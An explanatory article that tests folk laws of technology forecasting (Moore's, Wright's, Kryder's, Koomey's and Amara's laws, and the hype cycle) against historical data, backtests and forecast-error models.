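# The empirical track record of folk laws of technology forecasting

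## What these laws claim and how a claim about technology can be tested

Folk laws of technology forecasting are short, widely repeated rules about how technologies develop, or about how people misjudge them. Engineers, investors and journalists use them to guess what comes next. The word "law" overstates their basis, since some began as a trend in a handful of measurements and others as a remark that people liked to repeat.

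The best known is Moore's law, named after Gordon Moore of the chipmaker Intel, which states that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936, ties cost to experience instead of time, so that each doubling of the total number of units ever made cuts the cost of a unit by the same percentage. The S-curve describes growth that starts slowly, speeds up and levels off at a ceiling. Amara's law, named after the futurist Roy Amara, is that people overestimate what a technology will do in the short run and underestimate what it will do in the long run. The hype cycle, a chart that the advisory firm Gartner introduced in 1995, shows excitement about a new technology rising to a peak, falling into disappointment and recovering to a steady level as people learn what the technology is good for. There are also sayings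 about dates, most notably the joke that some technology, usually nuclear fusion, is "always thirty years away".

Folk laws that include a number, such as Moore's, are trend laws. The rest describe a direction, a shape or a mood. Testing whether any of them helps forecasters requires first working out what each one is a claim about.

### Four quantities

The National Academies' *Existing Technology Forecasting Methodologies* includes in technology forecasting any prediction of a technology's invention, timing, performance or rate of diffusion. For folk laws, four quantities matter. Performance is what a technology can do, or what a unit of it costs. Adoption is how many people, firms or countries use it, and how much; its spread is also called diffusion. Expectations are what people say or believe the technology will do, and researchers often gauge them by media coverage. Impact is the technology's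 effect on output, work or daily life.

Expectations and adoption can move in different directions at the same time, as they did for the web in the United States between 2000 and 2002. The Nasdaq share index, which included many internet companies, lost more than three quarters of its value between March 2000 and October 2002. Share prices are a crude measure of expectations, but a fall that large is strong evidence that expectations collapsed. Meanwhile, the share of American adults using the internet rose from 52% in 2000 to 55% in 2001 and 59% in 2002, according to the surveys behind Pew Research Center's *Americans' Internet Access* (2015).

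The impact of electronic commerce differed between retail and wholesale. According to the U.S. Census Bureau, online sales grew from 0.9% of American retail sales in 2000 to 1.4% in 2002, which was fast growth but still a very small share. Over the same two years, electronic orders rose from 7.7% to 11.7% of wholesalers' sales. A comparable change in retail took much longer. The online share of retail reached 16.1% in the second quarter of 2020, when the pandemic had shut many shops, according to the Census Bureau's *Census Bureau Provides Data on Fast-Growing Retail E-Commerce Sales* (2020).

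Meanwhile, performance was improving rapidly. Farmer and Lafond's (2015) estimates in *How predictable is technological progress?* work out to average cost declines of about 36% a year for computer memory and 44% a year for hard disks. These are averages over decades, so they give the general trend in the hardware under the web but not its exact speed during the 2001 crash.

In 2001, it was true that investors had oversold the web, and also that the web was spreading and the machines behind it were getting cheaper. These claims concern different quantities, so they don't conflict. If a folk law doesn't specify which quantity it describes, people making either claim can cite it.

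### Four questions to put to any law

1. Which quantity is it about?
2. Does it come with a date or a rate?
3. What outcome would count against it?
4. Which baseline does it have to beat?

It is hard to name the quantity a law predicts, even for trend laws. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) points out that no single number captures how good a technology is, since a computer, for example, has a speed, a storage capacity, a size and a price. The paper uses the inflation-adjusted cost of one unit because that measure suits many different technologies. But the unit can change over time, as a television set today is a different object from one made in the 1950s. The problem is worse for Amara's law, because the "effect" of a technology could mean its sales, its users or its contribution to the economy. On the hype cycle, the quantity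 changes partway along the curve. Linden and Fenn (2003), in *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles*, attribute the first rise mainly to the media and the later one mainly to better performance and growing adoption.

A dated forecast also needs a clear quantity before anyone can test it. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for old long-range forecasts that could be marked right or wrong, and gave examples of some that could and some that could not. A 1977 forecast put the average fuel efficiency of American cars in 2000 at 27 to 29 miles per gallon, which anyone with the statistics can check. A 1964 forecast that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988 gives dates but no standard of reliability. Another 1964 forecast placed a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991, but the decade in which it came true depends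 on whether "wide access" means thousands of users or billions.

Not every law states its rate per year. Under Wright's law, for example, a product's cost might fall by 20% with each doubling of cumulative production. Three doublings would then roughly halve the cost (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). That would take six years if cumulative production doubled every two years, and fifteen if it doubled every five. So a forecaster has to forecast production before using Wright's law to predict when the cost will reach a given level.

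A single doubling that took four years would contradict a strict reading of Moore's law. But cost data are noisy, and a sensible forecaster allows for some misses, so Farmer and Lafond attach probabilities to their forecasts. They put the chance that solar panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013 at roughly 5%. That outcome would count against their method without refuting it, but the method would be refuted if events it gave a 5% chance happened much more often than that across their data.

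A test also needs a baseline, a simple rival forecast that a law must beat to be useful. Muehlhauser gives the example of forecasting that world population in ten years will exceed 5 billion, which is too easy to earn any credit when it comes true. Possible baselines include random guessing, a poll of educated people and a straight extension of the past trend. The simplest is "no change", and how hard it is to beat varies enormously between technologies. In Farmer and Lafond's figures, coal costs about what it did in 1890 after inflation, so over a long enough span "no change" was an excellent forecast for coal. It was a very poor forecast for solar panels, whose price fell by a factor of about 2,330 between 1956 and 2013.

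### Checking a rule against the past

Researchers can test a forecasting rule without waiting twenty years by backtesting it, also called hindcasting. They pick a past year, make a forecast using only the data available by then, and compare it with what happened. Suppose a gadget cost $100 in 2000 and $59 in 2005, a fall of about 10% a year. A forecaster in 2005 who extended the trend would predict $35 for 2010, while the "no change" baseline would be $59. If the real price in 2010 was $42, the trend forecast was 17% too low and the baseline was 40% too high, so the trend was more accurate in this case.

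One round proves little, so Farmer and Lafond repeated the exercise from every possible starting year in their records. Each time, they used only the five most recent yearly changes in cost to forecast up to twenty years ahead, which produced 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies. Forecasts from neighbouring years share much of their data, so they are not independent tests, and Farmer and Lafond ran simulations to allow for the overlap.

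A flexible enough curve will fit almost any past data, so checking how well a curve fits the whole record is a weak test. Nagy and colleagues had to drop one of their six candidate formulas, a combination of Moore's and Wright's laws, because it matched the data used to fit it but produced large, erratic errors on data left out of the fitting. The choice of curve matters a great deal, and Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023) note in *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* that forecasters still have no generally accepted best method.

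Calibration, which is distinct from accuracy, is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If ten of twenty predictions come true, a forecaster who gave each a 50% chance was perfectly calibrated. One who gave each a 90% chance was badly overconfident, since about eighteen should have come true. Muehlhauser complains that people hardly ever attached probabilities to historical long-range forecasts, which makes this check impossible. A forecaster can also be well calibrated without skill, for example by giving every coin toss a 50% chance of heads, which is another reason to compare forecasts with a baseline.

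Survivorship bias, the error of judging a rule only on technologies that succeeded, can invalidate any of these tests. Funk (2017), in *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, looked up the market size, mostly as of 2015, of the forty technologies that MIT's magazine *Technology Review* had named as coming breakthroughs in 2001, 2003, 2004 and 2005. Four had sales above $10 billion: data mining, smart power grids, biometrics and distributed storage. A historian who looked only at those four would credit the editors with a perfect record, although only four of their forty picks had reached that size. Fourteen had sales under $100 million, and seven were described too vaguely for Funk to identify a market. Sales are only a rough measure of impact, and a decade or so may be too short a wait, since the 2001 picks generally had larger markets than the 2005 picks.

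The same bias can enter a careful study through the choice of data. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and removed 13 whose costs showed no statistically significant improvement, including crude oil and nuclear electricity. They state this openly, and their aim was to study improving technologies. But while costs fell significantly for all 53 technologies they kept, they did so for only 53 of the original 66, and a forecaster looking at a new technology does not know whether it will turn out like the 13 that were removed. Nagy and colleagues required at least ten years of cost and production records, which excludes a product that failed in its third year.

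### Sayings that fit every outcome

Survivorship bias makes rules that could have failed look more accurate than they are. Other rules, including Amara's law in its usual form, cannot fail because they give no dates for their predictions.

Digital music looked like a disaster after Napster, the file-sharing service that set off years of lawsuits while record revenues fell, but streaming later reorganised the whole industry. Digitopoly's *Amara's Law* (2026) treats this as an example of the law and describes the early trouble as "not failure, just a delay due to friction". Physicists first considered fusion as a power source in the 1920s and had the most widely used reactor design by the 1950s. People overestimated fusion in the short run, but it has not yet had the long-run effect that the law predicts. People also overestimated T-rays, a kind of imaging on *Technology Review*'s 2004 list,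 with a market that Funk put below $100 million about a decade later. Because the law sets no date for the long run, a defender could say that it is still to come in both cases.

So a success, a delay and an apparent failure are all consistent with the law, because it has no defined boundary between the short run and the long run. If someone had fixed the long run at twenty years, T-rays would have faced a deadline in 2024, and missing it could have counted against the law.

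Categories for exceptions can have the same effect. Linden and Fenn describe "fast-track" technologies, which skip the peak and the trough of the hype cycle, and "long-fuse" ones, which take a decade or two. They also describe "phoenix" technologies that repeat the cycle (artificial intelligence was one of their examples in 2003), "ghost" technologies that stall, and "extinct" ones that die on the way. Each label describes something real, but with all of them available, no single technology's history can count against the chart. Their claim that *most* technologies follow the pattern can still be tested by counting how many do.

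The saying that fusion power is "always thirty years away" is consistent with every year that passes without fusion power, and it would stop being true once fusion power arrived. A quicker test is to collect dated forecasts and check whether the forecast horizon, the gap between when a forecast is made and the date it is about, stays near thirty years.

It is reasonable to defend such sayings as useful rather than accurate, but their usefulness still has to be tested against a baseline. The National Academies committee argued that a forecast succeeds if it leads to better decisions than people would have made without it, so the baseline is the decisions they would have made otherwise. Digitopoly draws from Amara's law mainly a lesson in humility about the long run, and the same test applies to that lesson.

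Amara's remark can be tested if it is given specific time horizons, a named quantity and a set of dated forecasts. One can then count how many forecasts were too high and how many were too low. An older version of the remark already includes the horizons. Futility Closet's *Amara's Law* (2026) records that in 1965 the computing pioneer J.C.R. Licklider quoted a "modern maxim" that people overestimate what they can do in one year and underestimate what they can do in five or ten.

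| Folk law | Quantity | Does it give a number? |
|---|---|---|
| Moore's law | Performance (transistors per chip; in its general form, cost per unit) | Yes: a doubling about every two years, or a yearly rate fitted to each technology |
| Wright's law | Performance (cost per unit) | Yes, but per doubling of cumulative production, not per year |
| S-curve | Performance or adoption | Only once the forecaster has estimated a speed and a ceiling |
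| Amara's law | Expectations compared with impact | No |
| Hype cycle | Expectations at first, then adoption and performance | Rough durations, from two years to two decades |
| "Always thirty years away" | Expectations (the forecast date) | Yes: a forecast horizon that stays at thirty years |

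## Moore's law and the other laws of computing hardware

Moore's law makes a good first test because it predicts a specific rate, has a starting date and can be checked against more than fifty years of data. Gordon Moore made two forecasts, in 1965 and 1975, and neither exactly matches the rule people now quote.

### The forecasts of 1965 and 1975

In 1965 the magazine *Electronics* asked Moore, who ran Fairchild Semiconductor's research laboratory, what would happen to the industry over the next ten years. His answer, *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), is mostly about cost. An integrated circuit, or chip, is one piece of silicon that carries many components, such as transistors and resistors. Putting more components on a chip makes each one cheaper by spreading the cost of the silicon and its package. But a more complex chip is also more likely to have a fault, and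 past some point the cost of the rejects outweighs the saving. The cost per component is therefore lowest at some intermediate number of components. Moore estimated that this number was about 50 in 1965 and had been doubling roughly every year. He saw no reason for the rate to change much for at least ten years, so he projected 65,000 components in 1975.

The Computer History Museum's *1965* describes Moore's forecast as a line through five data points. He predicted that the number of components on a chip would double ten times in ten years, and the Los Angeles Times' *Better, Cheaper Chips* reports that it doubled nine times. The most complex chip he could point to in 1975, an Intel memory chip, had about 32,000 components. A forecast of no change would have been too low by a factor of about 500.

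Moore's forecast deserves a slightly lower score for two reasons. Only 16,000 of those components were transistors, as Semiconductor Digest points out, so the forecast was off by a factor of four if scored in transistors, as most people would now score it. Moore also forecast the chip size with the lowest cost per component but scored himself on the largest chip. He later argued that the two sizes can't be far apart, because the cost per component rises steeply beyond the cheapest size.

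Survivorship bias is a bigger problem. *Moore's Law at 40* (2006) describes a 1964 panel at which executives of other chip companies made forecasts. Patrick Haggerty of Texas Instruments expected that in about a decade the industry would make 750 million logic gates (small circuits that each do one logical operation) a year. Harry Knowles of Westinghouse expected 250,000 gates on a single wafer, the disc of silicon from which makers cut chips. Lester Hogan of Motorola expected a finished wafer to cost $10. If all three were right, the world's yearly output would cost $30,000 to make. Moore thought at the time that Haggerty was perceptive and Knowles ridiculous, but the industry reached Knowles's figure, and Haggerty's turned out to be a huge underestimate. With so many forecasts, one was likely to come close, and people remember the person who made it.

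The 1975 forecast is a better test because Moore's first forecast was already on record. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975), Moore, by then at Intel, split the past growth into parts. On the trend line, complexity had risen about 65,000-fold since 1959. The largest chips had grown about 20-fold in area, and finer lines packed about 32 times as many components into the same area. Together these account for a factor of 640, leaving a factor of about 100, which Moore credited to "circuit and device cleverness", mainly the removal of wasted space between components. The newest memory chips had almost no wasted space left, so he thought cleverness could add at most another factor of four. He concluded that the doubling time would lengthen from one year to about two by the end of the decade, and that chips would have "several million components" within ten years.

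Moore correctly predicted in 1975 that growth would slow, but it slowed at once rather than around 1980. In *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law* (1995), he explained that he had known about Intel's next two memory chips of the same type and had expected them to keep up the old pace for a while. Engineers then found that alpha particles from the packaging could erase bits, especially in this type of memory, so Intel never sold the new chips. Moore's 1975 projection gave about one million components per chip in 1980 and six million in 1985. Doubling every two years from 1975 would have given about one million in 1985.

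Moore's analysis was better than his forecast. The 1975 chip had 16,000 transistors, and in 1995 the industry was about to start selling a memory chip with 64 million. That is twelve doublings in roughly twenty years, or one every 20 months. The two remaining factors in his analysis together gave a 640-fold gain in sixteen years, which is also a doubling about every 20 months. Moore wrote in 1995 that he should have projected this rate.

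### Components, cost, speed and power

Neither forecast mentions 18 months, the figure people most often attribute to Moore. He denied ever giving it, according to *Moore's Law to rule for another decade*. It came from an Intel colleague, David House, who was talking about computer performance. The mistake also appears in *Moore's law, Wright's law and the Countdown to Exponential Space* (Berleant, Kodali and colleagues, 2021), which cites the 1965 article for a doubling every "18 months to 2 years", although the article gives one year.

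The confusion matters because several trends go by the same name, and they slowed at different times.

Moore forecast the number of components per chip, and this version of his law has lasted best. After growth slowed in 1975, the number kept doubling about every two years, and according to Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?*, the pattern has held for more than half a century.

Falling cost per transistor is a separate claim from the doubling of transistor counts, but Intel's *Press Kit* includes both when it defines the law as a doubling every two years "with minimal rise in cost". If a square inch of finished silicon costs the same, doubling the number of transistors on it halves the cost of each. That cost held steady for decades, and Moore liked to say that silicon sold for about a billion dollars an acre throughout his career. In Intel's 2003 *Keynote Transcript*, he said the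 average price of a transistor had fallen from about a dollar to two-tenths of a millionth of a dollar.

If the price of silicon per square inch rises, the cost of storing a bit can fall more slowly even while density keeps growing at the same rate. Three IBM engineers, Fontana, Decad and Biskeborn (2017), found this in flash memory, the kind of chip used in phones and memory cards. In *Moore's Law Scaling Realities for Storage Components*, they calculated that doubling density every two years means 41% more density each year and, at a constant price per area, a 29% lower cost per bit. Flash density was rising by a steady 33% a year, which should have cut the cost per bit by about 25% a year. It did over the eight years to 2016 as a whole, but over the last three of those years the cost fell by only 20% a year. The engineers concluded that making the cells smaller had begun to raise the cost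 of the silicon.

Growth in processor speed slowed earlier and much more sharply than growth in transistor counts. Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia, puts the yearly improvement of a single processor core at 52% up to 2003, 23% from 2003 to 2011 and 7% from 2011 to 2018. At those rates, speed doubles in about 20 months, more than three years and about ten years, respectively. In 2018 an engineer could truthfully call Moore's law healthy based on transistor counts or long dead based on how fast programs ran.

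Speed fell behind transistor counts because of heat. For a long time, shrinking a transistor made it switch faster and reduced the voltage and current it needed, so a given area of chip gave off no more heat than before, even with more transistors on it. Engineers call this Dennard scaling, after Robert Dennard of IBM. It broke down when parts of the transistor became too thin. By the mid-2000s one insulating layer was only a couple of molecules thick, and Moore described current leaking through it by quantum tunnelling. Designers could no longer lower the voltage with each generation as they had before. They still got more transistors, but they could not run them all faster without overheating the chip.

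The same breakdown slowed the trend known as Koomey's law, the growth in how much computing a machine does per unit of electricity. In 2011 the researcher Jonathan Koomey and his colleagues found that this efficiency had doubled every 1.6 years since the beginning of the computer age. In *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time*, he reported that the data from 2000 onwards gave a doubling time of 2.6 years, and he attributed the slowdown to the end of Dennard scaling "in 2000 or so". In *Our article, “Efficiency's brief reprieve”* (2015), he gave 2.7 years and expected that pace to last until 2020. Over ten years, efficiency grows about 76-fold if it doubles every 1.6 years, but only about 14-fold if it doubles every 2.6 years.

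The trend had changed about a decade before the paper that made it famous. A sixty-year average changes little when the last ten years depart from the trend, which is a good reason to distrust a doubling time fitted to a whole history.

### When a forecast becomes a target

Chipmakers need hundreds of suppliers to have new tools and materials ready at the same time, so the American industry began to publish roadmaps, which were shared plans for when each new generation of chips should arrive. A generation usually meant lines 0.7 times as wide as before, which roughly halves the area of a transistor (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). The 1994 roadmap scheduled one every three years, according to the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors' *Overall Roadmap Technology Characteristics* (2003). Manufacturers' data showed that production of four successive generations started in 1995, 1998, 2000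 and 2002, so three steps took seven years instead of the planned nine.

Moore thought the roadmap itself caused the speed-up. Once every company knew that its rivals were working to a three-year cycle, each tried to get ahead by moving in two. A company with older technology gets fewer transistors from the same expensive silicon and sells slower chips, so none wanted to fall behind.

People often call Moore's law a self-fulfilling prophecy, which raises the question of whether such a forecast counts as evidence for a law. The 1965 forecast counts as ordinary evidence, because there was no roadmap in its first decade, and Moore recalled that the industry did not explicitly analyse its pace at the beginning. Companies later aimed at the trend, so their staying near it is weak evidence that progress would have followed it anyway. They also beat the target, so the published forecast was partly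 self-defeating, in that it led to faster progress than it predicted.

The industry worked deliberately to make Moore's law come true, but this did not make the forecast less useful to a chip designer in 1995 who wanted to know how many transistors would be available in 2005. It matters a great deal to anyone who wants to apply the rule to another technology. The record supports the claim that the trend continues as long as enough people find it worth paying for.

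*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2017) estimates how much research it has taken to sustain Moore's law. It adds up research spending by 30 chipmakers and 11 makers of chip equipment, then divides the total by the wage of a skilled worker to get the number of researchers the money could have hired. That number rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while the number of transistors on a chip kept growing by about 35% a year. Growth per researcher therefore fell to one eighteenth of its 1971 level, a decline of 6.8% a year. On this accounting, the research effort of 1971 would have produced growth of only about 2% a year in 2014.

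The estimate of an 18-fold rise in research depends on which spending counts. When Bloom and his co-authors counted only the share of each firm's research that its patents linked to semiconductors, the rise was 8-fold. A broader count gave 26-fold. Intel's research alone rose 347-fold, largely because Intel was a young company in 1971, with 0.4% of the industry's research. The most serious risk is that the data omit early firms that have since disappeared, which would exaggerate the rise. The economists included several forgotten companies to limit this, and only a very large omission could account for even the 8-fold rise.

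When Intel set up its first factory in 1968, a typical piece of equipment cost about $12,000. Moore expected the equivalent in the late 1990s to cost $12 million, and he worried that costs were rising faster than the industry's revenue.

### Kryder's law

Hard disk makers also had a steep trend, roadmaps and strong competition, but their trend did not last. Disks are therefore the best available test of the idea that an industry can make a forecast come true by believing in it.

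Scientific American's *Kryder's Law* named the trend in 2005 after Mark Kryder, the chief technology officer of the disk maker Seagate. The law describes growth in density, the number of bits per square inch of disk, which had risen about 1,000-fold in fifteen years, doubling every 18 months. Network Computing's *Storage Density & Kryder's Law* quotes the popular version, a 1,000-fold rise every 10.5 years or a doubling every 13 months, and adds that the actual rate at the time of writing was 30% to 40% a year.

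Growth averaged 41% a year from 1956 to 2014, which is a doubling every two years, according to StorageNewsletter. But it was about 25% a year for two decades and 60% a year during a later burst.

Kryder's forecasts in the 2005 article can be checked because he gave dates. He expected 400 or 500 gigabits per square inch within four years, and the IBM engineers' figures show 530 in 2009. He expected a terabit (1,000 gigabits) per square inch in about six years, around 2011, but the figure that year was 750. The first commercial drive with a terabit per square inch came in April 2014, and the IBM series reached that level in 2015. His four-year forecast was therefore right, but his six-year forecast was three or four years too early.

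Kryder's next forecast was much less accurate. *After Hard Drives* (Kryder and Kim, 2009) projected disk drives forward to 2020 to compare them with 13 rival kinds of memory. According to *What Comes After Hard Drives?* (Zyga, 2009), the forecast was that if disks kept improving at their current pace, a small two-disk drive would hold more than 14 terabytes and cost about $40 by 2020. A typical drive in 2009 held half a terabyte and cost $100, so the forecast implied that the price of a gigabyte would fall from 20 cents to about 0.3 cents. In 2016 the price was still 3.9 cents and had been falling by 18% a year. To reach the forecast, it would have had to fall by nearly half every year for four years.

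Their forecast was conditional, and they needed it only to rank the technologies. They expected disks to still be cheaper than the alternatives in 2020, and in 2016 a gigabyte of flash memory cost eight times as much as a gigabyte on disk.

Growth in disk density began to slow in 2010. Density grew by 39% a year between 2003 and 2011, but by 14% a year over the eight years to 2016, and by 7% a year over the last three of those. David Rosenthal, who works on long-term digital storage, argued on DSHR's Blog (2017) that the slowdown started the year before the October 2011 floods in Thailand, which knocked out about 40% of the world's disk manufacturing. By 2014, he wrote, storage cost more than seven times what it would have if the old trend had continued. The IBM figures give a smaller gap of nearly five times, assuming prices would otherwise have fallen by 40% a year from 2010.

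Archives that relied on the trend could set aside too little money. Rosenthal had worked out how much an archive must set aside today to store a file forever. If storage prices fall by 30% to 40% a year, the later years cost almost nothing, so an archive that can afford the first few years can afford them all. If prices fall by less than about 20% a year, the sum needed rises quickly. He recalled that in early 2011 people widely treated a 30% to 40% annual fall as a law of nature. The industry then lowered its roadmap to 20%, and prices up to 2017 fell even more slowly.

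| Trend | Earlier rate | Later rate | Year of the bend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components per chip | Doubling every year | Doubling about every two years | 1975 |
| Computing per unit of electricity | Doubling every 1.6 years | Doubling every 2.6 or 2.7 years | About 2000 |
| Speed of a single core | 52% a year | 23% a year, then 7% | 2003, then 2011 |
| Disk density | 39% a year | 14% a year (2008–2016), 7% (2013–2016) | 2010 |
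| Cost per bit of flash memory | Falling 25% a year (2008–2016) | Falling 20% a year (2013–2016) | About 2013 |

### Forecasts of the end

Engineers have predicted the end of chip progress for almost as long as the trend has existed. Most of the warnings were about lithography, which uses light to print patterns on silicon, because it is hard to print lines narrower than the light's wavelength. Experts expected trouble at 1 micron (a thousandth of a millimetre) and then at 0.25 microns. In 1995 Moore could see no way for conventional optics to go beyond 0.18 microns, though he admitted that some people had said the same about 1 micron. By 2002 manufacturers were producing chips at 0.13 microns. By 2008 lithographers had a joke law, recorded in SPIE's *FAB Expectations*, that the death of optical lithography is "always seven years away". Engadget's *Koomey's law heckles Moore's in the post-PC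 world* lists obituaries for Moore's law itself from 2007, 2009 and 2010.

These forecasts failed for components per chip. For speed, an obituary in 2007 was four years late.

Forecasts of a slowdown are not always wrong. Moore himself forecast one in 1975, and his only error was to expect it later than it came. He had measured something that was running out. The lithographers mostly predicted a slowdown because they knew of no way forward, and other engineers kept finding one.

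The disk makers' forecast was partly right. A chart from Seagate (2009) marks one supposed physical limit on density as already "broken" and shows the then-current recording method reaching its limit between 0.5 and 1 terabit per square inch, with "additional innovations required at that point". Density did stall, at 0.75 terabits per square inch, in 2011 and 2012. But the chart projects growth of 40% a year through 2019, because Seagate expected the method's successor, heat-assisted recording, which warms each spot on the disk as the drive writes to it, to be ready in time. A trend that depends on successive technologies continues only if each one arrives on schedule. The chipmakers' replacements mostly did, but heat-assisted recording was more than a decade late.

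### The position in 2025 and 2026

In March 2026, Trantham reported in *Mass Capacity Storage in an AI Era* that Seagate had been shipping heat-assisted disks in volume for more than 15 months, and that two large customers had approved a version with 4 terabytes on each disk. Kryder and Kim had projected 7 terabytes on a smaller disk by 2020. Seagate's roadmap goes from drives of 30 to 36 terabytes in 2024 to more than 80 terabytes by 2033, or roughly 10% growth a year. That is faster than in the worst years of the last decade but far slower than Kryder's law.

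Whether recent chips have kept up with Moore's law depends on what counts as one chip. Nvidia's H100, an AI processor from 2022, has 80 billion transistors on a single piece of silicon. Its successor, Blackwell, announced in 2024, has 208 billion on two pieces joined together. The number of transistors per product therefore rose 2.6-fold in two years, ahead of Moore's law, but the number per piece of silicon, which is closer to what Moore meant in 1965, rose 1.3-fold, well behind it.

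Buyers of AI chips care more about price-performance, the number of calculations per second that a dollar buys. The research group Epoch AI studied 470 graphics processors, the type of chip most used for AI, released between 2006 and 2021. Price-performance doubled about every 2.5 years across all of them, and about every 2.1 years for the models that AI researchers typically used. In 2024 Epoch put the improvement at around 30% a year, close to the 2.5-year rate. A two-year doubling would be 41% a year, so AI hardware has been getting cheaper somewhat more slowly than a strict reading of Moore's law implies. After ten years, a fixed budget would buy about 16 times as much computation at a 2.5-year doubling, and 32 times as much at a two-year one.

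## Steady exponential trends tested across many technologies

Nagy and colleagues found that beer and gas pipelines, like transistors, got cheaper by a roughly constant percentage a year, though much more slowly. They disagree with Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates, who called exponential improvement "rare" and complained that computing had left everyone "spoiled and deeply confused", and they quote him because many people share his view. If many manufactured things behave this way, a forecaster can learn how far to trust a trend by checking it on dozens of technologies.

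### Two formulas that usually agree

Under the generalised version of Moore's law, the cost of one unit of a technology, after inflation, changes by the same percentage every year:

cost in year t = starting cost × e^(μt)

Here e is about 2.718 and μ (mu) is the yearly change in the natural logarithm of cost. Researchers use logarithms because a constant percentage change then plots as a straight line. When change is slow, μ is close to the yearly percentage change, so a μ of −0.10 means cost falls 9.5% a year. For transistors, μ was about −0.50, a fall of 39% a year.

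Wright's law replaces the calendar with experience, which researchers measure by cumulative production, Z:

cost = cost of the first unit × Z^ω

The exponent ω is negative when cost falls with experience. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, estimated it at −0.38 for solar modules. At that value, each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by about 23%, because 2^(−0.38) is about 0.77.

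Devendra Sahal pointed out in 1979 that Wright's law and Moore's law can describe the same curve. If cumulative production Z grows exponentially at a rate r, so that Z is proportional to e^(rt), Wright's law makes cost proportional to e^(ωrt), which is Moore's law with μ = ωr. In the solar data, cumulative production grew at a rate of 0.318 in logs, about 37% a year. With ω = −0.38, this gives μ = −0.121, which matches the value Lafond and his co-authors measured directly from the prices.

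Nagy and colleagues found that cumulative production grew roughly exponentially for almost all of their 62 technologies. This is partly because a running total smooths out good and bad years. In the data on Japanese beer, the standard deviation of yearly growth was about 9 percentage points for production but only 1.6 points for cumulative production. Some of the smoothness also comes from an assumption. Records rarely go back to the first unit, so Lafond and his co-authors estimated the missing early production by assuming that production had always grown at its average recorded rate.

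The laws disagree only when production departs from its usual growth. If a government pays for twice as many solar panels as the market would have bought, the Moore's law forecast of next year's price stays the same, while the Wright's law forecast falls.

### Backtests of the rival formulas

Nagy and colleagues compared six formulas on yearly records that ran from 10 to 39 years. The six were Moore's law, Wright's law, Wright's law with a one-year delay, Goddard's law, and two combinations: Wright's law with Goddard's, and Wright's law with Moore's. In Goddard's law, cost depends on annual production, because large factories are cheaper to run per unit. The researchers measured each error in the backtest as the difference between the logarithms of the forecast and the actual cost.

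Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. Goddard's law did worst over short horizons, which suggests that cumulative production holds information that yearly production lacks. The combination of Wright's and Goddard's laws did worst over long horizons, probably because its extra parameter let it fit noise. The other combination had already been excluded for overfitting. Moore's law fell somewhat further behind Wright's over long horizons, but the difference was of borderline statistical significance.

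Forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas. Beer, sodium, refined sugar and aluminium were among the easiest to forecast.

Lafond and his co-authors compared Wright's law and Moore's law again on 51 products. They used the 53 technologies in Farmer and Lafond, except for DNA sequencing, which had no production data, and electric cookers, whose production had not grown. For the Wright's law forecasts, they used the true figures for future production, an advantage no real forecaster has. Even so, Wright's law did only slightly better than Moore's law, mostly at the longest horizons, where there were few forecasts to compare. When one law overshot, the other usually overshot by a similar amount. A 2008 test by Stephan Alberth had found Wright's law much better, but he measured forecast horizons in doublings of production instead of years.

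For forecasting costs at a given date, Moore's law is about as accurate as Wright's law and more convenient, because Wright's law also requires a forecast of production, which can be very uncertain. In *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026) estimate with 90% probability that the world's yearly solar electricity in 2050 will be between 18 and 290 petawatt-hours. If cumulative production of modules varied by the same factor of 16, Wright's law with an exponent of −0.38 would give costs almost three times as high at the low end of production as at the high end.

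These three backtests share authors and draw mostly on one collection of records, the Santa Fe Institute's Performance Curve Database, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent confirmations would be. *Forecasting technological progress* (Lafond, 2025), a chapter for a Santa Fe Institute book, brings together a decade of this work at Oxford's Institute for New Economic Thinking. There is little research elsewhere. Tsai and colleagues went through 5,498 search results for studies that extrapolate technology trends quantitatively, and 25 met their criteria.

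### How large the errors should be

A forecast is much more useful with a realistic estimate of its error. Farmer and Lafond worked out how large the errors should be and checked the result against their 6,391 backtested forecasts.

They began by changing how the forecast starts. Nagy and colleagues drew a straight line through the logarithms of past costs and read the forecast off the line. This causes trouble when the latest cost is far from the line. The price of solar panels had risen in the years before 2009, partly because materials had become dearer, so their forecast began with a sudden drop back to the trend. Farmer and Lafond start from the latest cost and assume that it follows a random walk with drift:

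log cost this year = log cost last year + μ + noise

Each year's noise is a random shock with a standard deviation of K. In this model, shocks are permanent. If a shortage raises the price by 10%, later prices fall from that higher level at the usual rate, with no tendency to return to the old trend line.

To forecast τ years ahead, the forecaster takes the average of the last m yearly changes as an estimate of μ, multiplies it by τ and adds the result to the latest log cost. The forecast can be wrong for two reasons. New shocks will arrive, and τ of them add K²τ to the variance of the error. The estimate of μ is also slightly off, because it is an average of only m noisy changes and so has a variance of K²/m. The forecaster repeats that same mistake for every year of the forecast, which adds K²τ²/m. Together:

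variance of the forecast error = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

Suppose K is 0.1, which is about the value in Farmer and Lafond's data for a technology that gets 10% cheaper each year. With ten past changes and a ten-year horizon, the variance is 0.01 × (10 + 100/10) = 0.2, so the standard deviation is about 0.45. An error of 0.45 in logs is a factor of about 1.6 either way. If the technology costs $100 today and μ is −0.10, the central forecast is $37, with roughly a two-in-three chance of a cost between $24 and $58.

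In this example the two sources of error contribute equally to the variance. But at twenty years the variance is 0.01 × (20 + 400/10) = 0.6, and two thirds of it comes from the uncertain trend. The standard deviation is 0.77, which corresponds to a factor of 2.2. Long records are therefore most useful for long forecasts.

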